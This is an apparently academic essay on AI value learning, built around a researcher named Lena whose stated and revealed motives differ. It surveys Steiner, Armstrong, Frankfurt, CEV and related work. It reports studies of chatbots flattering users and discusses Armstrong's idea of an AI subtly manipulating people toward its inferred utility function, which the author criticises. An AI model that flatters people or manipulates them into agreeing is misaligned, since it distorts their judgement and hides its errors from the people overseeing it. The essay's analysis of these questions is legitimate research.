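The evidence from working adults is also weak. Kehr's *Implicit/Explicit Motive Discrepancies and Volitional Depletion Among Managers* reports a study of 82 German managers that measured the gap between their implicit motives and the motives they claimed for themselves. He used pictures with ready-made statements because managers in his pilot studies tended to drop out when he asked them to write stories. Managers with a larger gap had lower well-being at the start, with a correlation of −0.27. Five months later, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Kehr suggests that people with a large gap need more willpower because they have to push themselves towards things they don't enjoy. The managers with larger gaps did report less use of techniques such as cheering themselves up or keeping their attention on a task.

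All these studies are correlational, and the same people rated both their progress and their mood. A cheerful week could raise both ratings. An experiment would be more convincing, and Schultheiss describes one that he and two colleagues ran with 74 students. Some students learned how well their goals fitted their motives, some also practised bringing the two closer, and a control group did neither. Fit improved for achievement and influence goals but not for relationship goals. Happiness and life satisfaction did not improve detectably, and the effect on symptoms of depression was at best marginal. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

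Lena's stories might contain a good deal about influencing people, which is the closest thing they measure to a wish for recognition. If so, and if the effect is real and fairly large, an assistant that found her only quiet projects could leave her successful but feeling rather flat. The designer could check her stories quickly, since Nilsson and colleagues report that automatic coding takes less than a hundredth of the time of human coding.

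That still wouldn't show that influence is one of her values. She may know that obscure work makes her less happy and choose it anyway, because children with malaria matter more to her than her mood. Schultheiss himself thinks people get much of their sense of purpose from the goals they consciously adopt, and suspects that pleasure without such goals is fleeting. He also reports that people who were strongly committed to a goal made reasonable progress whether or not their motives supported it. So an assistant that helps Lena pursue her stated goal would not be pushing her towards something she cannot do.

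The research also suggests a way to use the evidence without overruling Lena. In several experiments, participants who vividly imagined pursuing a goal and paid attention to how it felt then committed to goals that reflected their implicit motives, unlike participants who had not done this exercise. Most of these experiments were small, as Schultheiss acknowledges. But a value learner could invite Lena to imagine five years of prominent projects and five years of obscure ones, and let her decide what to make of the difference in how they feel.

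### Harm to other people

Other people besides Lena could lose out if we trust her account. Suppose that whenever she picks one project of a pair, the other goes to a junior colleague. She says she chooses for the patients' sake, with no thought of who will be noticed. He received the less visible project in 14 of the first 20 pairs and in four of the ten anonymous pairs. We would expect this difference if the prospect of credit affects how she divides the work, although with so few anonymous pairs it could still be chance.

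A value learner that treated Lena's account as final would have no reason to look at this pattern. Her account may be sincere and still help her avoid an unwelcome fact. In the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, many participants passed up free information about how their choice affected a stranger. Lena may likewise never have counted who gets which project, though her colleague has an interest in someone doing so.

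This is a strong argument for building an accurate model of Lena, but it supports the predictive standard less than it seems to. Under that standard, once the best model includes her wish for recognition, the assistant should serve that wish as one of her values. It would then have a reason to keep steering the prominent projects towards her at the colleague's expense, even though the accurate model reveals that this is unfair.

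The colleague's interests count as well as Lena's, and that principle protects him whichever account of her values is right. If Lena believes in sharing credit fairly, her own values also give the assistant a reason to show her the figures. If she doesn't, no method of finding out what she values will protect him, so the designer has to set limits on what the assistant may do for her. The accusation could also be false, and an AI that acted on it without telling Lena would then be treating her unfairly.

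### The best prediction contains no wants

The arguments above point to weaknesses in people's accounts of themselves, but the predictive standard also has a problem. Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, notes that the most predictive description of a human being is a microphysical one, which lists atoms and the laws they follow and contains no wants, beliefs or values. A value learner that chose its model by predictive accuracy alone would therefore end up with one that contains no values to learn.

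Nobody could use a model of Lena's atoms, because we can't work out their state by watching her and no computer could calculate what they will do next. Steiner agrees, and limits the discussion to models that people can fit to real data and run. But the same difficulty can arise with those models. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models did, although its designers gave it no separate component for what a person wants. A designer who ranked models of Lena by accuracy alone could easily end up with a similar model, and would still have to decide how to infer her values from it.

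Nor is there a single most accurate model. As Steiner points out, the best model for predicting whether people will laugh at a joke may differ from the best one for predicting whether they will finish a course of antibiotics. A model that does well on Lena's choice of projects may do badly on which ones she sticks with after the publicity fades, or on what she will say about them in ten years. Someone has to choose which of these behaviours the model should predict, and the choice affects which values come out. (Steiner takes this as a reason to judge models by their purpose, which also allows separate models for prediction and for values.)

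Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerned where to draw the line between a person's goals and their errors. Steiner's point is that before anyone can draw that line, they have to choose a level of description at which people have goals at all, and accuracy doesn't determine which level to choose.

### Competent preferences

To fix this, Steiner proposes looking for values only in models that describe the person as an agent, someone who wants things and acts to get them. He favours the ones that predict a lot for their size. A preference is "competent" if treating the person as having it helps predict what they do in a wide range of situations.

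His example is a preference for two bananas over one. The preference is competent if it predicts a person's choices at different times of day, in different places and with different wordings of the question. It is incompetent if the answer changes with the order in which the person hears the arguments, even if they firmly say they prefer two. A competent preference can also go unsatisfied. Someone who has never received more than one banana at a time may still behave in ways that make sense only if they would have liked two.

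Such preferences need not form a complete theory of the person. Steiner compares them with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. The law works well under some conditions and badly under others, but leaving out the molecules isn't considered a flaw. In the same way, "Lena likes recognition" could be a useful generalization about her even if it isn't the most fundamental description of her brain.

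One way to make this precise is to measure predictive usefulness in bits and subtract the length of the model, also in bits. A model is one bit better than a rival if it makes the observed choices twice as probable. Lena's first 20 choices were about 39 times as probable under the status model as under the model in which she cares only about patients and sometimes slips. Adding recognition to her goals therefore gains

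log₂ 39 ≈ 5.3 bits.

Suppose that it takes 10 extra bits to describe this goal. Over 20 choices, adding the goal improves the model's fit by fewer than 10 bits, so the simpler model wins. Over 40 choices in the same proportions, the improvement is about 10.6 bits, just enough to justify adding the goal. The result therefore depends on the period over which the designer measures usefulness. An assistant built to help Lena for a few months and one built to help her for a whole career could attribute different values to her, even if both expected her to keep choosing at the same rate.

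The measure also fails to distinguish the model in which Lena values status from the one in which the prospect of credit triggers a bias. The two models make the same predictions, are about equally long, and both describe her as an agent. If one were two bits shorter in some programming language, that would be a strange reason to decide whether she values fame.

Steiner regards competence as only a step toward the answer. He admits that he cannot say exactly which models count as describing an agent, and he calls this "magic", his term for something that should be possible but that nobody knows how to carry out. The model must also represent what a person is able to do. Some sequence of movements that Steiner could physically make would produce a cure for cancer. Because he doesn't make them, a naive model might infer that he prefers people to have cancer.

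He also separates competence from importance. A person can be consistent about bananas and confused about justice, yet care far more about justice. Lena may choose her coffee more predictably than her projects. Steiner thinks this has a limit, since it is hard to see how a preference could matter much to someone if it were useless for predicting anything they did. Lena's concern for patients probably meets this condition, because it may predict her choice to go into malaria research, even though it poorly predicts which of two malaria projects she takes.

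Competent preferences can also conflict. Steiner wants bacon and wants to stay slim, and both wishes help predict what he eats. In some conflicts, one preference is so much more useful for prediction that the answer is clear. He recalls dolphin trainers who gave the animals a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool. The dolphins began to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. The trainers clearly wanted a clean pool, because a model in which they wanted a pool full of scraps would predict almost nothing else they did. In Lena's case, though, caring about patients and wanting recognition both help explain her record, and knowing that both preferences are competent does not tell an assistant how to weigh one against the other.

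Cases in which people have no competent preference to violate are even harder. An AI might learn to produce work that looks good to people who can't judge it, and their behaviour would give no sign that they objected, even though something had gone wrong. Steiner thinks the problem in such cases is often the process, and that people's objections to it are meta-preferences. People also rely on meta-preferences when they call one pattern in their behaviour an addiction and another a real preference. Steiner's rule therefore gives weight to how people want others to model them, which brings back the kind of self-description that the predictive standard was supposed to replace.

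### What accuracy can correct

Lena's account of herself includes factual claims. She believes that the prospect of credit makes no difference to her choices, and she may believe that obscure work would make her just as happy. An accurate model can show that she is wrong about either. It can also reveal effects on other people that she has not noticed, such as how her colleague's projects have turned out. A value learner should use the best available model for all these purposes, even if it attributes to her a motive she rejects.

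The assistant cannot learn from the model which result to aim for. Suppose Lena will face another 20 pairs of projects. If the status model is right, she will choose the visible project about 14 times with her name on the results and about 8 times without it. An assistant that wants to help her patients should suggest leaving the names off, because about six more of her choices would then go to the project that does more good, with a gain of h each time. An assistant that wants to bring her recognition should keep the names on and look for more visible projects like those 14. Both plans use the same two forecasts, and better forecasts would improve either plan but would not be a reason to prefer one over the other.

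## Using the person's own endorsed account as the standard

The assistant can use Lena's own account to choose between those two plans. She says she works for patients, so it should suggest leaving the names off the results. Under the endorsement standard, her account is decisive even though it probably includes a false belief about how credit affects her. Defenders of this standard have to explain why someone who is wrong about what motivates her should still decide what counts as her values.

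### Modelling people the way they want to be modelled

In *Goodhart*, the last in a series of posts on value learning, Charlie Steiner argues that nobody has true values apart from some way of modelling them. Even if we knew everything about Lena's brain, we could describe what she wants in several ways, so someone has to choose how to model her. People have preferences about how they are modelled, and an AI built to serve their preferences has no obvious reason to ignore these. Steiner concludes that the AI should learn how people want to be modelled and choose its model accordingly.

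The last step is open to challenge because, even if the facts don't settle how to model Lena, her employer or the designer could decide instead of her. The best answer is that anyone who decides for her is also acting on a preference about how to model her, and usually has less at stake than she does. That is a reason to let Lena draw the line between her goals and her errors, but it gives her no authority over whether credit changes her choices, which is a factual question.

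In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner sketches a procedure in which an AI generates a huge variety of models that predict the world and include some claim about what a person values. The AI scores them using starting rules, such as how well they predict for their complexity, and labels that people supply for some of the data. It then searches the high-scoring models for preferences about the modelling itself. For example, a smoker's behaviour may fit a desire for cigarettes very well, while the smoker wants others to model the craving as an addiction. The AI adjusts its scoring rules slightly to respect that preference and repeats the process.

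The procedure is circular, because the AI needs a model of the smoker to learn how the smoker wants to be modelled. Steiner accepts this, and thinks we may want an AI to reason about us in a particular way without any deep justification. But because of the circularity, the result can depend on where the designer starts, as a small calculation for Lena shows.

Suppose the AI gives 60 per cent of the weight to the bias pair, in which she values only patients, and 40 per cent to the status pair. The bias pair includes a sincere wish that others treat the pull of credit as a bias. In the status pair, Lena asks for this treatment only to look modest, and would really like recognition to count. Let q be the bias pair's share of the weight, and let each round multiply the odds in its favour by

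2^(2q − 1),

so that the odds would double if it had all the weight. The first round multiplies odds of 1.5 by about 1.15, which raises the bias pair's share to 63 per cent. After ten rounds it has 99 per cent. If it had started with 40 per cent, it would have ended with 1 per cent.

In this version, the loop only magnifies the lead the starting rules gave one description. That changes if the status pair also includes a real wish to be free of the pull, as it would if Lena enjoyed recognition but regretted enjoying it. Both descriptions then support the same change to the rules, so the odds double every round, and the bias pair ends above 99 per cent from either starting point. Before relying on the loop, a designer should find out whether the rival models agree about the person's meta-preferences.

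Steiner has not formalised any of this. He lists the missing parts, which he calls "miracles", including how to elicit preferences about modelling and how to translate them into changes in the scoring rules. My-model-of-me preferences may also conflict, and the sketch has no settled way to combine them.

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who told Sotala that a character need not care what the player wants, treats the choice of level as a normative assumption. He also doubts that the deeper level could hold the values at issue. An inborn circuit can mark a scuttling spider as frightening, but it can't refer to fairness or flourishing, which people have to learn about. Concern for strangers with malaria presumably depends on learned concepts too. This is a good reason to keep Lena's patients among her values, but not to exclude recognition, since wanting the respect of fellow scientists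 also depends on learned concepts.

### Wanting a desire to win

Philosophers have given more direct reasons why a person's own stance should matter. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compares two drug addicts who crave the drug but also want to stop taking it. One doesn't care which desire wins, while the other wants it to be the desire to stop. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. By forming it, the unwilling addict identifies with the desire to stop and withdraws from the craving. When the craving wins anyway, he can meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own".

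The two addicts might take the drug equally often, so we might not be able to tell them apart by their behaviour. Yet someone who wanted to help would treat them differently, and would hardly bring the unwilling addict more of the drug just because he reliably takes it. This claim about helping goes beyond Frankfurt, who was explaining what makes someone a person with free will, but it seems plausible that helping someone means helping with the desires they identify with.

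If Lena admits that she enjoys recognition but wants her concern for patients to decide which projects she takes, she is in a mild version of the unwilling addict's position. Frankfurt's argument therefore supports her if she disavows the desire for recognition, but not if she denies having it, because a person can only withdraw from a desire she has. The argument doesn't always favour the nobler motive. Frankfurt also describes an addict who is happy with his craving, and if Lena were equally happy to want recognition, recognition would be one of her values.

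The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. Lena could also have a third-order desire to stop worrying about her motives. Frankfurt's answer is that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves nothing further to ask. But people can be decisive out of habit or fear, so decisiveness explains how the questioning ends but doesn't show that it ended in the right place.

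### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran offers a different source of authority in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally answer by thinking about the weather, not by searching your mind for a belief. In answering, you make up your mind about the question as well as report what you think. Moran calls this avowing an attitude, and contrasts it with attributing the attitude to yourself based on evidence, as an observer would.

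Moran imagines a patient whose analyst convinces her, with good evidence, that she believes someone betrayed her. When she considers whether that person really did betray her, she may conclude that they didn't. She can then attribute the belief to herself but can't avow it, and more evidence about herself would not cure this estrangement from her own attitude.

Lena can likewise ask whether more recognition is worth helping fewer patients. If she concludes that it isn't, she has decided what to pursue, which a forecast of her choices can't do for her. This supports a disavowal and one reading of a denial. "I don't work for status" may mean that she sees no good reason to work for status, and she has considerable authority on that question. But if she means that the prospect of credit doesn't affect her, she is making a causal claim, which she can't establish by deciding how much recognition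 is worth.

Lena can't ignore the forecast either. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. The gambler would be evading his decision if he treated it only as evidence about what he will probably do, but he would be foolish to disregard his history of broken resolutions. An assistant can respect Lena's decision and still tell her that she will probably choose the visible project in 14 of the next 20 pairs if her name is on the results.

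### Descriptions that change what they describe

Charles Taylor argues in *Human Agency and Language* (1985) that how people describe themselves can change what they are describing. In his view, feelings such as guilt and shame involve a sense that something matters in a particular way. That sense depends partly on how the person understands the situation, so a new understanding can change the feeling. Someone who feels guilty about a practice may come to believe that nothing is wrong with it. The guilt may then disappear, and if it persists, it will feel different, more like a leftover from their upbringing than a response to having done wrong.

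Taylor thinks people can sincerely misinterpret what matters to them, and that a good interpretation has to be faithful to a sense of importance they may not yet have put into words. But he also thinks a person's description of a motive partly makes the motive what it is. If he is right, an observer can't always establish what the motive is first and then check the description against it.

A person's understanding of her feeling helps to determine what she felt, so her account deserves some weight even when she denies the model's description. Suppose Lena loved the ceremony where she received a prize for her work on malaria, and the value learner describes her feeling as pleasure in status. She says it was relief that people were finally paying attention to malaria. The value learner shouldn't treat "status" as the neutral description and "relief" as an excuse, but it can still test her account.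 If the attention to malaria pleased her, she should be nearly as happy when a colleague wins the prize for similar work.

In *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), Victoria McGeer argues that people use folk psychology to regulate behaviour as well as predict it. When people say what they believe or want, others rely on it, and expect them to explain themselves, apologise or change if they act differently. Through this practice, people learn to act in ways that fit what they say. Their self-descriptions deserve some trust because people can make their own descriptions true, much as someone who makes a promise is well placed to know what they will do.

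On this view, Lena's "I work for patients" is partly a commitment about her next 20 choices. If she took the visible project only 8 times, even with her name on the results, she would have kept that commitment. If she took it 14 times and shrugged when anyone asked why, her words would have lost most of this kind of authority. McGeer's argument therefore supports a denial as a statement about the future, but Lena's later choices can't change why she made the first 20. A value learner would be wrong to treat her later restraint as proof that credit had never influenced her.

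The same process could make a false attribution come true, as when Lena accepts the status model and begins to act on it. But she is governing herself when she sets out to live up to her own description, whereas if she drifts into living up to one that a machine supplied, the machine has partly determined what she is like.

### Accounts that serve the person who gives them

The endorsement standard is open to an obvious objection, which is that people can disavow an unattractive motive without giving anything up. Lena can say that she doesn't want recognition to count and go on collecting it. That wouldn't show she was insincere, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict also keeps taking the drug. A better test is whether she accepts help in advance, as someone who really wanted to be free of a craving would often be glad to have a friend lock the drug away. The assistant could offer to leave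 the names off all of the next 20 projects, with no way to put them back. If she agrees, she is giving up recognition, and her disavowal deserves more weight. If she refuses, she may only be worried about losing the grants that credit brings, so the assistant should ask why before it concludes anything.

Endorsement can also go wrong because of how other people have treated the person. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster analyses preferences that people adapt to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Feminist philosophers have applied the idea to women who accept less than men because they have grown up expecting less. Lena's disavowal might have this history. Perhaps her first supervisors gave the prominent projects to men and praised her for not minding. Her wish for recognition would then be reasonable, though she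 has learned to be ashamed of it, and an assistant that hid her name at her request would deny her recognition as her supervisors did.

A related problem arises for people whose principles are worse than their feelings. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), use such cases to argue against the view that a person's real self is the part they endorse. Huck disavows his sympathy for Jim, but it seems to be as much his own as the principles he learned from a slave-owning society. Jim's interests are reason enough for an AI not to help Huck turn him in, but the standard would still be wrong about Huck's own values.

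Defenders can reply that the standard should be the account a person endorses after reflection. They would have the assistant tell Lena about the pattern in her early career, introduce her to women who seek credit openly, and ask her again. Anyone who combines the two standards must then decide how much better informed a person has to be before her endorsement counts. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because some people would keep an adapted preference through any amount of reflection. Overruling them is also a problem, because many women who decline recognition have thought about it carefully. A designer who assumed that oppression explained every modest woman's preferences would be as condescending to them as their old supervisors were.

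### When the correction needs correcting

If Lena tells the value learner which of her statements to trust, that assessment may also be misleading, as Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions*. His example is someone who says "I am not racist" and then adds that the previous statement was true. A database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths has the same problem, because the labels are also human answers. If one group labels another group's statements, the AI learns to judge the second group's biases through the biases of the first.

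This is a serious difficulty for Steiner's loop, which uses a person's preferences about how the AI models her to correct its first model. Her request, "Please treat my interest in credit as a bias", could itself be an attempt to win esteem. Steiner's AI would infer such preferences from her behaviour as well as her words, so it need not take the request at face value. But that inference would again depend on how the AI models her.

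As a partial remedy, Armstrong proposes that designers first identify the main emotions people care about and the stories they tell about themselves, and train the AI to recognise these before it learns from people's answers. He illustrates the idea with three experiments that change how much people will pay for a product. In the first, they hear an irrelevant number. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them. In the third, the seller does the same while the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the effect of the number a bias and the reaction to public treatment perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. The number has no bearing on anything people care about in their stories about themselves, while their standing in front of others plainly matters to them.

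This remedy may work against Lena's own account. Public credit is closer to the broadcast than to the irrelevant number, so an AI that had learned the usual stories would lean towards counting her response to it as a value, although she doesn't count it as one in her own story. Armstrong concedes that people's stories are inconsistent too, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. His remedy gives the AI better categories for interpreting what Lena says, but somebody still has to decide whether the common story or her own takes precedence.

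### Whose values does the observer see?

If other people decide which of Lena's motives are really hers, their own morals are likely to affect the answer. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied beliefs about the "true self", supposedly the deepest and most authentic part of a person. Observers were more likely to attribute someone's behaviour to their true self when the observers thought the behaviour was good.

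Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans. In one, participants read about people who had changed, for instance from a neglectful parent into a loving one or the reverse, and rated on a nine-point scale how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so people do not see only good behaviour as reflecting the true self. The other study described people whose views or behaviour had become more liberal or more conservative. Liberal participants rated the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservative participants rated them 5.57 and 6.63. This interaction between participants' politics and the kind of change was much larger than in the original study.

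Strohminger, Knobe and Newman's *The True Self* reviews wider research showing that people readily accept that bad motives are part of someone's mind, but are reluctant to place them in the true self. People judge themselves and others alike in this way, and the pattern appears in several cultures. What they see as the true self depends on their own values. For example, people who think homosexual desire is wrong tend to see the true self as the part of a person that resists it. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, because it depends on the observer and no evidence seems able to refute it.

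Anyone who builds a value learner is such an observer. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) applies the same explanation to beliefs about what a person values, which a value learner has to infer. A designer who admires selflessness will find it natural to put Lena's concern for patients in her goal and her interest in credit in the planner. A designer who thinks scientists should be ambitious may do the opposite just as confidently. Our confidence that Huck's sympathy belongs to him could have the same source. A language model that has learned folk psychology from text has probably picked up the habit too.

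A designer can test for this by reversing the case. Imagine a researcher who says she works for fame and has no special interest in patients, but who chose the project that would help more patients in 14 of 20 pairs. If the value learner infers that she values patients despite what she says, and that Lena does despite her choices, it is selecting the motive it rates as better instead of following the predictive or the endorsement standard.

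These findings don't necessarily discredit endorsement as well, even though Lena judges her own motives in the same way. If people place in the true self whatever they value, her judgement about which motives are really hers is evidence of her values, while a designer's judgement about her is evidence of the designer's. Frankfurt's argument also requires only that Lena have a preference about which desire should win, and she can have that preference whether or not she has a hidden true self.

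### When deference becomes flattery

A system that defers to people's accounts of themselves can end up telling them what they like to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

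Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, neither the warmth of the reply nor telling people that a human had written it significantly changed the effect on their judgements. The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more apologetic. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

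*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Lena's case, because it measured how people saw themselves. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, brief conversations about politics with agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their views and more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

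An assistant that kept telling Lena she is unusually free of ambition could lead her to endorse that description, and her endorsement is what its designer checks for. This is strong evidence against using whatever a person accepts at the moment as the standard.

The predictive standard handles flattery worse than the endorsement standard does, so flattery is not evidence in its favour. Users return to chatbots that flatter them, so a model that predicts their behaviour well could easily represent them as valuing flattery. Steiner makes this point about manipulation in general, arguing that an AI that assumes people can't be manipulated will infer from their high ratings that they love being deceived. Calling something manipulation means that the person would not endorse the preference it produces, so a designer can't describe what the flattering assistant is doing wrong to Lena without some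 appeal to what people would endorse.

Deferring to Lena about her values also doesn't require agreeing with her about the facts. If she wants to choose projects based on her concern for patients, that gives the assistant a reason to correct her when she misjudges which project would help more of them, even if she would rate the assistant higher for keeping quiet.

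## Combining the two standards and choosing an action

An assistant that corrects Lena's factual mistakes but lets her choose the goal uses part of each standard. Researchers in AI, philosophy and economics have developed other ways to combine what people do with what they accept about themselves, and these can lead to different advice.

Suppose a funder offers Lena three new malaria projects. Project A would help 100 patients and bring her 2 units of recognition, on a scale that the value learner has built from her past choices. B would help 60 patients and bring 9 units, and C would help 90 patients and bring 7. If only patients count, she should take A. If recognition counts too, and her record suggests that she would trade 8 patients for one unit of it, the scores are

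A: 100 + 8 × 2 = 116
B: 60 + 8 × 9 = 132
C: 90 + 8 × 7 = 146

and she should take C. More generally, A is best if a unit of recognition is worth fewer than 2 patients, C is best between 2 and 15, and B is best above 15.

### Adding up partial preferences

Armstrong has sketched a procedure for turning a person's conflicting wishes into a utility function, which scores every way the world might go. The procedure starts from partial preferences. Each one compares two situations that differ in one respect, as when someone wishes they were rich rather than poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels.

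Armstrong looks for partial preferences in the mental models that people think with. His impossibility proof concerned only behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out. The status pair and the bias pair predict the same choices, but they could correspond to different thoughts in Lena's head. She has the wish for status if she imagines her colleagues praising her and wants that to happen, but not if she merely overestimates how many patients a prominent project will help. Armstrong acknowledges that he is still making a normative assumption that these inner comparisons are what we should mean by preferences.

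Nobody can yet read such models from a brain, so the AI would mostly have to ask the person. Armstrong would limit it to short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation can create new preferences. The AI would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up by weight. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights but don't automatically override other preferences, so a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

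Suppose Lena wishes that recognition did not influence her. If this wish lowers the weight of recognition from 8 to 4, C still beats A by 118 to 108. If it lowers the weight to 1, A wins by 102 to 97. The result depends on how strongly she disavows the motive. Someone who only denies having a motive may have no wish that would lower its weight.

Armstrong also separates wishes about the world from wishes about oneself. Wanting somebody to understand black holes, for example, is different from wanting to understand them oneself. Lena's account of herself seems to include both kinds, since she wants patients to recover and wants to be a researcher who works for them. If credit keeps her working on C, that project could satisfy the first wish but conflict with the second. Armstrong suggests that wishes about oneself may be more fragile. An AI could combine them by a rule close to taking the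 lowest score, he suggests, so that a gain on one could not easily make up for a loss on another.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner likes this proposal more than most but thinks it relies too heavily on hand-designed parts. Image recognition had the same problem, and it improved when researchers replaced hand-made features with bigger models and more computing power. He is also wary of meta-preferences, because people often state rules for reasoning about values that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. For example, an AI that followed the sensible-sounding rule "Put my principles before my feelings" for Huckleberry Finn would have helped him turn Jim in.

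Armstrong points out that when an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably say no. He suggests involving people in building the utility function, and adds that an AI might subtly manipulate them towards the result if we were confident it was safe. One reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. The reader seems right, and the manipulation would also hide mistakes. Lena's refusal is one of the few signs that the AI has weighed her wishes wrongly, and the AI would lose that sign if it talked her into agreeing.

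### What Lena would want if she knew more

Endorsement is more convincing when it comes from someone who knows the facts. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) uses this idea to define what is good for a person. Applied to Lena, the definition starts from an improved version of her who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and perfect skill at working out how to get what she wants. What is good for the actual Lena is what this improved Lena would want her to want, given her actual situation.

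*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes this wording as an attempt to avoid a known fallacy, roughly that of assuming that whatever suits the improved person also suits the actual one. The improved Lena might never lose interest in obscure work and might choose A for herself. But if she knew that the actual Lena often gives up on such work, she could advise her to take C.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, discusses Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help him more, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want those. Zhuang accepts that this account works for means to an end such as health, but doubts that it works for things people enjoy for their own sake. In Zhuang's example, David doesn't know that there is a music festival near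 his flat. If we use what David enjoys now to predict what an informed David would want, the account depends on his present state of mind after all. It also misses people who would love music but have never heard any. If we instead use what he would enjoy once he knew everything, it is unclear why this should matter to a man who feels nothing for music today. If we can't predict it at all, the account rests on a personal desire that it doesn't explain.

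A value learner would face the same difficulty with Lena. Suppose it predicts that she would come to love fame if she had enough of it. She might take that as a reason to avoid fame. Railton is also defining what is good for a person, and Lena may care more about her patients than about her own good.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a related goal for an extremely advanced AI. The basic idea is that helping someone can mean going against their decision so that they get what they wanted. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows where it is would help him by handing him box B.

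Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the AI should ask what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it does, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most people's wishes would then agree. The original wording, quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that we would be "more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky meant this for decisions about humanity's future, and most people have no view about which project Lena should take, but a designer could apply the same conditions to one person. If Lena knew herself perfectly, she could not mistakenly deny having the motive, so the only remaining question would be whether she disavowed it or accepted it.

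The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has leaned towards the view that our values are what an idealised version of us would value, but he doubts that this view can settle what we should value. One of his examples is Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a desire to impress a friend. A fully informed Lena might likewise reject her concern for patients if she learned that it began as a way to win praise, and so give up the value that her own account put first.

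Carlsmith's main worry is how to choose the idealisation. What someone ends up valuing may depend on the order in which they learn things. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. Reading it could count as becoming better informed or as brainwashing, and we can't settle which from the reader's later approval. If we use a person's present attitudes to choose the idealisation, we can't question those attitudes. If we use their idealised attitudes, the choice is circular, like choosing the best voting system in a vote held under the best voting system. A being with full information might also be so unlike us that we could not understand its wishes. Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them.

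These doubts also matter in practice for a value learner. A designer who had the simulated Lena first read ten biographies of famous scientists might get a different result from one who had her first spend a month on a malaria ward, and nobody could check either result against the real Lena. The approach is much safer when it corrects a belief about how to reach a goal the person already has, as with the milk and the diamond. Even then, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke who does so only because they believe it is harmless. An assistant can often avoid the question by telling the smoker about the risks and then finding out what he wants. It can also tell Lena how likely she is to finish each project. If she then chooses C, the assistant doesn't need to simulate her.

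### Which of Lena's choices should count

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, which gives no clear answer when their choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) keep choice as the guide and don't try to find the motives behind it. In their system, one option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the person picks each option some of the time, the rule leaves the two unranked. Lena took the visible project in 14 of 20 pairs and the other project in 6, so the rule ranks neither kind of project above the other if we treat all 20 pairs as the same kind of choice.

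Bernheim and Rangel would make the rule more useful by discarding choices in which people misunderstood their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. We don't conclude that they want to be hit. Evidence for discarding a choice can come from a test of what the person knew, their own statement that they overlooked something, or even a brain scan.

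A designer could therefore ask Lena how many patients she had expected each project to help. If she had overestimated the number for the visible project in all 14 cases, the designer could discard those choices. The remaining six would favour the projects that help more patients, which suggests taking A. But she also chose the visible project in four of the ten anonymous pairs, so the designer would need evidence that those choices were mistakes too.

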